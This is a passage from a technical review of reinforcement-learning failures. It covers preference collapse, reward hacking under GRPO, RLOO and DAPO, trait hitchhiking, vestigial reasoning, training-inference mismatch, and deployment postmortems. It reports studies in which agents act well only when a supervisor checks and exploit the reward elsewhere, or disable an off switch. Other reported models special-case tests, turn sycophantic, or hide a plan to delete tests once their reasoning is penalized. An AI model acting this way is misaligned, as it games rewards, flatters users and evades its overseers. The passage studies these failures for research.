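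These two failures have different causes under the terms used here. Q-learning's estimates were misleading about the current reward, which is an optimizer-side error. For population-based training, the cause depends on the scoring rule. If the rule is the immediate reward in a given situation, the outer procedure departs from it. If the rule is the average reward over a run, the outer procedure is the better optimizer, and it exposed a flaw in the rule that didn't show with short-sighted learners, much as the high scores of empty translations didn't show with beam search. Krueger and colleagues' view is closer to the second reading, since they describe the incentive as present all along but hidden from the simpler algorithm.

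In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training made predictions accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and more. The faster learning doesn't explain all of the change, because when Krueger and colleagues compared systems at the same accuracy, population-based training was associated with larger shifts in users above 60% accuracy, though with smaller shifts below it.

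The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners among several copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then improves the next learner's situation instead of its own, so the outer procedure is less likely to copy it. In the simple tests, this usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news recommender.

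### Supervisors that override an agent's actions

An optimizer can also make a difference that more training would never remove. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces the action they choose. They compared four algorithms:

- **Q-learning** values a situation by its best available action, even if the supervisor would never allow that action.
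- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the next action that the agent's policy would choose.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action actually carried out.
- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and keep those that earn more reward.

In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort, which gives a reward of −3. The environment reverses the agent's choice of simulation or reality 10% of the time. The averages in the table follow from these rules, without discounting.

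| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit, must abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

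Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, provided they keep trying every action in every situation. The two algorithms therefore get low reward because their update rules are built on the assumption that the agent's choices will take effect, not because of bad luck or too little training.

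Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality, where the supervisor did not stop it. From the supervisor's point of view, this was the worst behavior of the algorithms tested. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here because they openly try to exploit the flaw, which reveals that the reward is wrong.

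Ignoring interventions is not always safer. In a second environment, an agent could disable its off switch to avoid interruption. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. The designers would want an agent to leave both the switch and the whisky alone, but none of the algorithms did. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored changes to their actions in both environments, so they left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies took those changes into account, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

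### Preference collapse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also give skewed results with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimizer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the goal is for a model's answers to reflect how many people prefer each one. The usual KL penalty stands in the way, because the best policy under it is

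$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The reference model's habits therefore remain as a factor in the result.

Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and the only possible answers are tea and coffee. People prefer tea 60% of the time, and the reward model represents this exactly. The reference model suggests tea 10% of the time. With β = 1, tea gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and coffee gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the trained model suggests tea only 14% of the time. If the reference model had suggested tea 1% of the time, the trained model would suggest it 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which an answer many people prefer almost disappears, *preference collapse*.

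A weaker penalty does not solve the problem. At β = 0.1, the model would suggest tea 87% of the time, and with no penalty it would always suggest tea, which has the higher reward. A β of about 0.16 would give the desired 60%, but a question with different preferences or a different starting point would need another value.

Xiao and colleagues found the conditions for such collapse in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open language models. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt, the reference model often assigned one an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preference probabilities were more even. Length may be part of the reason, because long answers, like long translations, are usually far less probable than short ones.

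One experiment replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The policy that maximizes this new objective matches the reward model's preferences exactly. On its own, the bonus made OPT-1.3B produce very improbable text, so the final version keeps a KL penalty for answers to which the reference model gives low probability. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Because the new objective targets this mismatch directly, the results show that the method works as designed, but not that people find the answers better.

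Whether preference collapse is an optimizer-side error depends on whether the KL penalty counts as part of the optimizer or part of the objective. If the specified reward is the reward model's score alone, the penalty is part of how the optimizer pursues it, and the skew arises between the specified reward and the surrogate objective. If the designers specify the score minus the penalty, the optimizer does what they asked, and the error is in the objective. The skew would persist with new samples or random seeds, which favours treating it as an error in the objective, but changing β would alter it with the reward model fixed, which favours treating it as an optimizer-side error.

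On both readings, the penalty is only partly responsible for the error. The designers in this example want the policy to answer "tea" 60% of the time. Maximizing expected reward cannot express that goal, because without a penalty the best policy always picks the more popular answer. Reward maximization therefore causes one error and the penalty causes another, and for most values of β the two do not cancel.

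### Reward hacking under several policy-gradient methods

Comparisons of policy-gradient methods under one reward often appear as side experiments, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. *TIER* (2026) trained a model to use software tools with GRPO and two related methods. All three reached high reward, and the paper concluded that the reward's design mattered more than the algorithm. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to use tools in several languages and found that 66.9% of calls were correct with GRPO and 58.4% with PPO. Models with similar rewards can behave differently, so *TIER*'s result is weak evidence of what its three models learned. The second paper compares each method's best checkpoint, so some of the difference may come from luck in which checkpoints were selected.

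Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking directly in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. (They are a different team from the one that analysed GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) Their models received an image and a question, and were meant to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. To compare algorithms, they used a deliberately bad reward. One exact refusal sentence scored 5, other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" scored 1, and everything else scored −1, with deductions for length, so the highest-scoring policy refuses every request with that one sentence.

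One experiment used GRPO, RLOO and DAPO to train models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a much larger model classified which answers were hacks. The hack rate was 48–53% under GRPO and 67–68% under RLOO at every size. Under DAPO it fell from 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 48.5% for the 4-billion and 45.5% for the 8-billion.

All three methods produced a great deal of hacking and made answers to harmless requests worse, as one would expect if the reward is the cause. The results differed in how much hacking occurred and whether larger models hacked less.

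GRPO, which Yao and colleagues describe as the most robust of the three algorithms, may only have been the slowest. In the smallest model, RLOO reached high reward first, DAPO next and GRPO last. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is the exact refusal and the other seven earn −1. RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of 6, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the advantage to about 2.6. RLOO can therefore move towards the refusal faster at the same learning rate, although common training software rescales updates and could remove part of this difference.

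Comparing models at equal reward would help settle the matter. With this reward, a model that hacks less has usually also optimized less, because the highest-scoring policy is known and consists entirely of the hack. The rates of 67–68% may be close to the maximum, since correctly refusing a risky request does not count as hacking.

The runs also differed in ways other than the algorithm. RLOO subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, which can itself change how training goes. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with model size to its separate upper and lower clipping limits, but they did not test this by changing the limits alone. DAPO's lead over GRPO in the largest model is small for a test of 500 questions, so the change in ranking is weak evidence that DAPO resists hacking better at that size.

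## Experiments in which a correct reward still yields unwanted behaviour

Reward hacking usually starts with a bad output that earns a high reward. Researchers can rule out this cause by rewarding only good outputs, or by training only on outputs they have checked, and then see whether bad behaviour increases anyway. If it does, training must have strengthened something that the reward or the check doesn't cover, such as a habit of reasoning that often accompanies good outputs.

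### Honest answers from a dishonest prompt

In 2025, researchers used this design to increase hacking in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model wrote short programs and could see the test cases for each one, but one test case was always wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception, which the researchers counted as a hack.

The researchers first generated answers with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and 28% of the answers were hacks. They drew ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, and used a language model to catch any remaining hacks. They then checked by hand and removed two or three more, which left 146 honest answers. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on these answers, either with the original system prompt or with its encouragement to hack removed.

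On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked less than before if training had included the original prompt, and more if it had not. Both training sets used the same honest answers, so the labels can't explain the difference.

The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. Some readers objected that the result is unsurprising given such suspicious reasoning. The researchers replied that most of the texts looked innocent. In a random sample of ten, they judged two clearly suspicious and one borderline.

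Training on honest answers can increase hacking, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that with the dishonest prompt, the model thinks about the tests in 60% of its answers. It hacks in 40% of those and 10% of the others, which makes 28% overall. After the hacks are removed, half of the remaining answers contain thoughts about the tests. Now suppose that without the prompt, the model thinks about the tests in only 10% of its answers. With the same hack rates for each group, it hacks 13% of the time. If training raises the 10% to 50% and changes nothing else, the overall hack rate rises to 25%. Training on honest answers should also make hacking less likely whether or not the model thinks about the tests, but the rates for both groups would have to fall by about half to cancel the increase.

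In this example, the filter reduces the share of thoughts about the tests from 60% to 50%. The increase comes from switching prompts, because the model learns to reason without the prompt as it did with it. A model that already thinks about the tests most of the time would learn less from such data. That fits the results for other OpenAI models trained on the same answers. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates.

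In every model, training without the dishonest prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The effect is therefore not purely *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from a closely related model's outputs that have no visible connection to the trait. The increase was largest in GPT-4o-mini, which had generated the data, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

The researchers also reported that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. The ordinary training kept the dishonest prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to, which makes the comparison less striking. The researchers had not yet trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would test their explanation most directly. They also think that switching prompts is almost certainly not why today's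 leading models hack.

### How a trait spreads alongside reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers to the prompts it trains on, so new habits can't come from a switch of prompts. A habit can still spread if it is more common in rewarded answers than in others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to track traits under natural selection.

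Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and T its average over all the model's answers. Let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average is then

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The covariance is the *selection* term, which is positive if the update favours answers with more of the trait. The other term, *transmission*, measures how the trait score of a given answer changes. It is zero for any trait a reader could judge from the text, since a flattering answer is still flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

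Suppose a model opens half its answers by praising the question, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. An update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and that of every wrong answer by 2/3.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with praise | 30% | 45% |
| Correct, without praise | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong, with praise | 20% | 13.3% |
| Wrong, without praise | 40% | 26.7% |

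Praise rises from 50% to 58.3% of answers. The covariance of ω and s equals this increase. The average of ω times s is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2/3, or 0.583, and subtracting the product of their averages, 1 × 0.5, leaves 0.083. If updates of this kind continued until every answer was correct, praise would reach 75% and stay there, even though it never makes an answer better.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update, whatever caused it. It also requires the new model's probabilities, which are known only after the update, so Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting tool and not a way to forecast training. They report that it closely tracked measured changes. This match shows that they could estimate the terms well from samples, but it does not test why the traits changed.

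The simplest experiment used 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. Some actions also had a trait that did not affect reward but was correlated with quality, positively in some runs and negatively in others. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

A perfect optimizer would have produced the same pattern. If half of all actions have the trait and its underlying correlation with quality is 0.5, about 83% of the best actions have it. Always choosing the best action would therefore raise the trait's frequency from 50% to about 83%. The experiment shows how a trait can spread under a reward that doesn't depend on it, but this can happen without any optimizer error.

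### Hints that are usually right

An experiment with a language model does point to the optimizer. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

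To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed each of 512 test questions with two different wrong hints and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time showed almost no such effect. With more accurate training hints, some models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. This happened with one of three random seeds at 50% accuracy, and with two of three at both 75% and 90%.

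These models did not maximize their reward. A model that follows every hint is correct only as often as the hints are, so it earns at most about 75% of the available reward when hints are right 75% of the time. The same model trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly. Doing the arithmetic would therefore have earned more reward in every condition. The reward was the same for all seeds, so which models became sycophantic depended partly on chance in training. Runs lasted only 100 updates, and longer training might have corrected some of the sycophantic models.

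The researchers also tracked traits inside Qwen3.5-2B while it learned to solve school mathematics problems, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. To keep each answer's trait score fixed, they trained only the layers after the one they measured. Features that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those linked to wrong answers generally became less active. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving. Checking a model only at the end of training would not show when such changes happened.

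### Behaviours that earn the same reward

In the example with praise, the update multiplied the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the share of correct answers that contained praise stayed at 75%. Ordinary policy gradient doesn't preserve such proportions. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies this in Shang and colleagues' setting, where each option's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

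Suppose two options both earn 1, with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and everything else earns 0. Both have an advantage of 0.6, but the more common option's score grows three times as fast. This widens its lead, which further increases the difference in growth. Geodesic prove that with exact gradients and very small steps, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good options always moves further in favour of the one that started ahead.

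When the two options start equal, exact gradients keep them equal, but sampling breaks the tie. Whichever option the model happens to try more often in the first few updates gains a lead and tends to keep it. In simulations, larger steps and smaller batches made the final results vary more.

The optimizer causes this distortion, unlike the spread of a trait among the best actions. The reward favours neither option, and exact natural policy gradient would keep their ratio fixed. However, each model has only three options, and Geodesic present the models as a source of intuition, not as evidence about language models.

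### Reasoning that no longer does anything

The same account may explain why trained models write reasoning they don't need. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* proposes that much of the text a model writes before its answer is left over from training and no longer has a function. Early in training, certain sentences may appear alongside correct answers or help produce them. Later the model learns to reach the answer without them. Sentences that no longer affect the answer don't affect the reward either, so training doesn't select against them.

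Andy Arditi trained a model to approve or reject loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote its reasoning first. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with the request for reasoning also removed from the prompt.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial. That is possible, but if guessing would be right half the time, a score of 81.3% means that the model answered without guessing in only about 63% of cases. The reasoning may still have contributed to the answer in the rest.

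Arditi and colleagues showed selection more directly by varying the hidden rule and counting how often the model mentioned the attribute the rule depended on. If the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, a model that mentions income will usually decide correctly, so training makes such mentions more common. If the rule is to approve applicants with a *negative* net income, a model that mentions income will usually favour those with a positive one and be wrong. Training therefore suppresses mentions of income, even as the model learns to base its decisions on it. The model's reasoning then conceals the real basis of its decisions, although nothing in the reward favoured concealment.

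One reader objected that a penalty on length would remove most useless reasoning, and that the known examples came from models trained without one or tested in unusual conditions. The reply in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* agrees that such a penalty would probably work, but warns that it might teach models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. So the hypothesis applies mainly to training without a length penalty.

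In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's reasoning affects its answer. They cut off the reasoning after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with that answer's probability after the full reasoning. The average difference, on a scale designed for comparing probabilities, is the *causal importance* of the reasoning. It is zero if the model's answer is already fixed before the reasoning starts.

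Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence and little usable content, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well or better.

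Useful reasoning can still get a low score, because the measure averages over the whole text. Suppose the first quarter of the text raises the probability of the answer from 25% to 100%, and the rest only repeats it. The score would be about 0.1 (with natural logarithms), even though the model needed that first quarter. The comparison with models trained to answer directly is therefore stronger evidence. It shows that those tasks don't require reasoning. But some of the reasoning may never have been useful, in which case "vestigial" is the wrong word.

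### Varied training and seeking reward

Safety researchers are most concerned about *reward-seeking*, a model's habit of working out what will earn reward and then doing it. With a correct reward, a reward-seeking model behaves well during training, but it may behave differently when it isn't being graded or when it predicts that the grader will reward something its users don't want.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when reward-seeking would spread. In the model, every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and each kind has its own level of skill in each training environment. Practice improves skill, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate if it starts out more successful and the other kind doesn't catch up quickly, or if the two start out equal and reward-seeking improves faster.

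Adding environments favours reward-seeking in this model, provided that reward-seeking has an initial advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills do. It can then start out rarer and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. On a log-log plot, the boundary between cases where reward-seeking comes to dominate and cases where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

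*Physics of RL* assumes that training continues until nothing more changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. It predicts that making training more varied without adding computation favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. In an extreme case, if 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 1,000 updates of practice. With 1,000 environments, the trick gets only 10, while a strategy that carries over perfectly still gets all 10,000.

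The prediction applies to any general strategy, not only reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well. The model in *Physics of RL* assumes that ordinary skill doesn't make reward-seeking more effective, which its author considers unrealistic, and it ignores the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. Its most important assumption is that reward-seeking has an initial advantage. When the reward is correct, a system that does the task well can get as much reward as one that thinks about the grader, and in *Physics of RL* both eventually reach the same level of skill. Any advantage for reward-seeking must therefore come from what happens during training before they reach that level.

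Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

Reward hacking is weak evidence that models want reward, though it is often cited as support. A model that writes the expected test results into its program may do so because similar programs earned reward in the past, without aiming for reward. *Physics of RL* makes the same point with a model that memorizes a good action for every training situation and never represents reward. A clearer sign would be a model that abandoned the task whenever it could get more reward another way, such as by tampering with the grader. A statement like "this will get a higher reward" is also ambiguous, because the model may have picked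 up the phrase from text about AI and use it only to mean doing well.

This argument doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can appear in their answers early in that training. If those answers tend to score well, training can strengthen the thoughts along with the answers.

### Rewards that leave out the reasoning

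One could object that the rewards in these experiments were not correct. If designers care how a model reasons or whether it flatters people, a rule that checks only final answers leaves out part of their goal, and the failures come from the objective. Two proposed remedies fit this view because they change the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait. Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that influences the answer and that another model can follow. The reasoning improved in both respects, and accuracy matched that of training on correct answers alone.

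The reply is most convincing when good and bad behaviour earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic model two motives that lead to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. The learning curves are identical whichever motive becomes dominant, so no optimizer could use the reward to tell them apart. Which one becomes dominant still depends on the starting mix and on chance in the early samples. That part is due to the optimizer, by the test of whether new samples could change the result.

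The reply doesn't work for the arithmetic hints, because that reward already favoured doing the arithmetic. It explains only part of the GPT-4o-mini result. A grader that read the reasoning would have rejected many of the answers, but those answers reduced hacking when the prompt was unchanged.

Grading the reasoning can also backfire. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass coding tasks by deleting the tests. When the model was trained only on outcomes, it stated this plan openly. When training also penalized it for mentioning the plan, it wrote what looked like a long, sincere attempt at the problem and then deleted the tests with barely a hint beforehand.

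Changing the model's starting point can help even when the reward stays the same. Yu and colleagues first trained models on a small set of good reasoning examples, then applied the usual reward, which depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The reasoning influenced the answers more from the start of reinforcement learning, and its influence grew during training.

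## Reports from large training runs and deployed systems

Generating answers takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning for language models. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, cites an estimate of about 80% of each training iteration. Developers therefore generate the answers with an *inference engine*, a program tuned for speed, and compute the updates with a separate program, the *trainer*. Both load the same weights, but they give slightly different probabilities to the same token.

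The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. The two programs add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the order can even change with the number of answers a program handles at once. Some developers accept a wider gap in exchange for speed. Qiu and colleagues ran the engine with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which made generation up to 44% faster.

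The gap is worst in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a program selects, and that change affects all later layers.

Many developers also let the engine keep generating while the trainer works, so the engine's weights are several updates old. Policy-gradient methods assume that answers come from the policy they update, and both old weights and rounding break this assumption. Researchers call this *training-inference mismatch*. It is an optimizer-side error because the reward stays the same.

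### A training run with no mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. It shares the trainer's model code and computes every sum in a fixed order, which makes it somewhat slower. The researchers used a plain policy gradient to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They did two runs, one generating answers with VeXact and the other with vLLM, a widely used engine.

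| | vLLM, before the decline | vLLM, after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Score on AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The decline began after step 280. Only the engine differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin training. In a smaller model, the two programs agreed closely on most tokens but gave a few of them probabilities that differed by a factor of almost three.

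GRPO divides each token's current probability by its old one, which the trainer can either recompute or take from the engine's records. Neither choice prevented the training reward from falling in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93. The results were similar with other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model.

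Recomputing hides the mismatch because the trainer then compares its own probabilities with each other. Estimates of the KL divergence stayed almost level for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Recorded probabilities reveal the mismatch, but the gradient still improves the trainer's version of the model, and the improvement may not carry over to the engine. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. This result fits the explanation, but ten steps cannot show that these errors caused the later decline.

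### Numerical differences and stale weights

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources with one extra calculation. Let p be the trainer's current probability for a token and q the engine's. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the probability the trainer computes when it loads the engine's older weights. Then

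$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

In one experiment, two small Qwen3 models were trained for 40 steps on Countdown arithmetic puzzles. One engine used 8-bit numbers and up-to-date weights, while another used 16-bit numbers but kept its initial weights throughout. The numerical discrepancy with the 8-bit engine stayed near 0.02 per token, or about 2% of the probability, while the lag with the engine that kept its initial weights grew by two orders of magnitude.

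Qiu and colleagues also found the discrepancy stable in an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, but in a mixture-of-experts model it kept growing, even with a 16-bit engine. They used each batch for only one update, so stale weights are an unlikely cause. They attribute the growth to the two programs selecting different subnetworks more and more often.

Stale weights are dangerous because the errors they cause compound. Suppose the engine's old weights give a bad token a probability of 50%, but training has already cut that probability to 5%. An up-to-date engine would rarely produce the token, so training would hardly lower its probability further. The stale engine still produces it half the time, and training lowers its probability again each time it appears. This widens the gap between the trainer and the engine, so the next update overshoots even more.

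Li and colleagues tested for this loop by comparing two corrections that leave different amounts of the error. If the error had a fixed size, the difference in how far the weights moved would grow in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. The difference grew faster than that in all three runs at both learning rates.

### Importance weighting and its limits

The standard correction, *importance weighting*, multiplies each token's contribution by p/q. In the example above, the bad token gets a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, which reduces its influence to what it would be with an up-to-date engine.

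When the engine gives a token far too little probability, that token can dominate a batch. If p is 5% and q is 0.1%, for example, its weight is 50. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such tokens occur in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Their upper bound on the error from noise was more than 20 times higher with exact weights than with no correction. Trainers therefore cap the weights, often at 2. The token in this example then counts for only 4% of what it should, so the cap reduces noise but brings back some bias.

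A fixed cap also affects tokens unevenly. Suppose a token's odds are three times as high in the trainer as in the engine. The weight is 2.8 if the trainer gives the token a probability of 10%, but only 1.02 if it gives 99%. A cap of 2 affects only the first weight. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as the trainer's probability rises. On three mixture-of-experts models, it gave the best average accuracy of the methods they compared.

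*Score centring* instead subtracts the remainder that an equal push on every token leaves when the answers come from another policy. The push cancels out only if the answers come from the policy being trained. However, each token's advantage is still weighted by how often the engine produces the token, rather than how often the trainer would.

Whether that matters depends on the size of the gap. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the better one is worth 1 more, and p and q are now its probabilities. The correct update to its score is p(1 − p), while centring gives q(1 − q). With a small numerical difference, such as p = 0.80 and q = 0.79, the updates are 0.160 and 0.166. With a stale engine, such as p = 0.95 and q = 0.50, they are 0.048 and 0.250, so centring makes the update about five times too large.

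The results for the smaller model, which solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training, follow this pattern.

| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit engine | Accuracy with stale engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weighting | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No mismatch to correct | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The test had only 64 puzzles, so the differences among the three corrections with the 8-bit engine mean little. The drop for score centring with the stale engine is much larger. In earlier experiments by Marek and Ryabinin, PPO's clipping had the opposite weakness, as it worked with stale weights but failed with a low-precision engine. Li and colleagues explain that clipping can limit movement away from the weights that generated the answers but does not correct a numerical difference that was there from the start.

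Importance weighting also breaks down if the engine's model weights get too old. In the larger model, the run left its normal range at step 11, when the importance weights had become so uneven that the batch's effective sample size was less than half its token count. Li and colleagues propose centring the numerical part of the importance weight, clipping the part due to lag, and copying new model weights to the engine whenever the effective sample size falls below half the token count. Copying the model weights prevented collapses in the larger model. In the smaller one, the full method reached 31.7% with a stale engine, no better than combining the two older corrections.

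### A collapse that lowers the reward

A mismatch collapse looks like over-optimization on a plot of held-out accuracy. In both cases, accuracy rises, peaks and then falls during training, and stopping at the peak would have given a better model.

The training reward can usually be used to distinguish a flawed reward from a faulty optimizer. A model that exploits a flawed reward earns more of it, but in the mixture-of-experts run the reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and accuracy fell too. The VeXact run earned 0.753 under the same reward rule. The optimizer therefore left the mixture-of-experts model at least 0.498 below the reward it could have earned, and a flaw in the reward can't explain that gap.

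The resemblance is closer for the surrogate objective, because an update can raise the probability the trainer assigns to good answers without improving the answers the engine generates. The surrogate objective, as the trainer calculates it, then improves while the specified reward does not.

### A sampler fault in a deployed model

The program that generates answers can also fail after training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made some Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. One was in the step that picks the next token.

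Language models often sample only from the most probable tokens. Finding these exactly in a large vocabulary takes time, so Anthropic's servers used a faster, approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned badly wrong results. If a model gives the right next token a probability of 95% and the operation drops that token, the next token has to come from those that share the other 5%.

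An earlier workaround for a related rounding problem had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in late August. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some users of two other models. The company switched to an exact top-k operation, even though it was slightly slower.

The model still ranked the right token first, but the server failed to return it, much like a search error in translation. Neither the reward nor the weights caused this failure. Users saw only that the answers had got worse, which a bad training update could also have caused. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. The bug was also hard to reproduce because it came and went with unrelated changes, such as turning on debugging tools.

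### Two failures traced to the reward

OpenAI's account of a sycophantic model instead points to the objective. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

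Pre-release measurements fit that explanation. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Asking more users for ratings would probably have produced more approval, because the flaw was in what the ratings measured. The diagnosis remains uncertain because the update combined several changes, and OpenAI published no comparison that removed them one at a time.

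*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives numbers for a similar failure in a small search agent that answered questions by looking up documents. The reward function gave points for correct answers and for basing answers on the retrieved text, and penalized excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Accuracy on held-out questions fell from an average of 26.8% around step 500 to 19.9% by step 1,000, when the reward was about 0.50.

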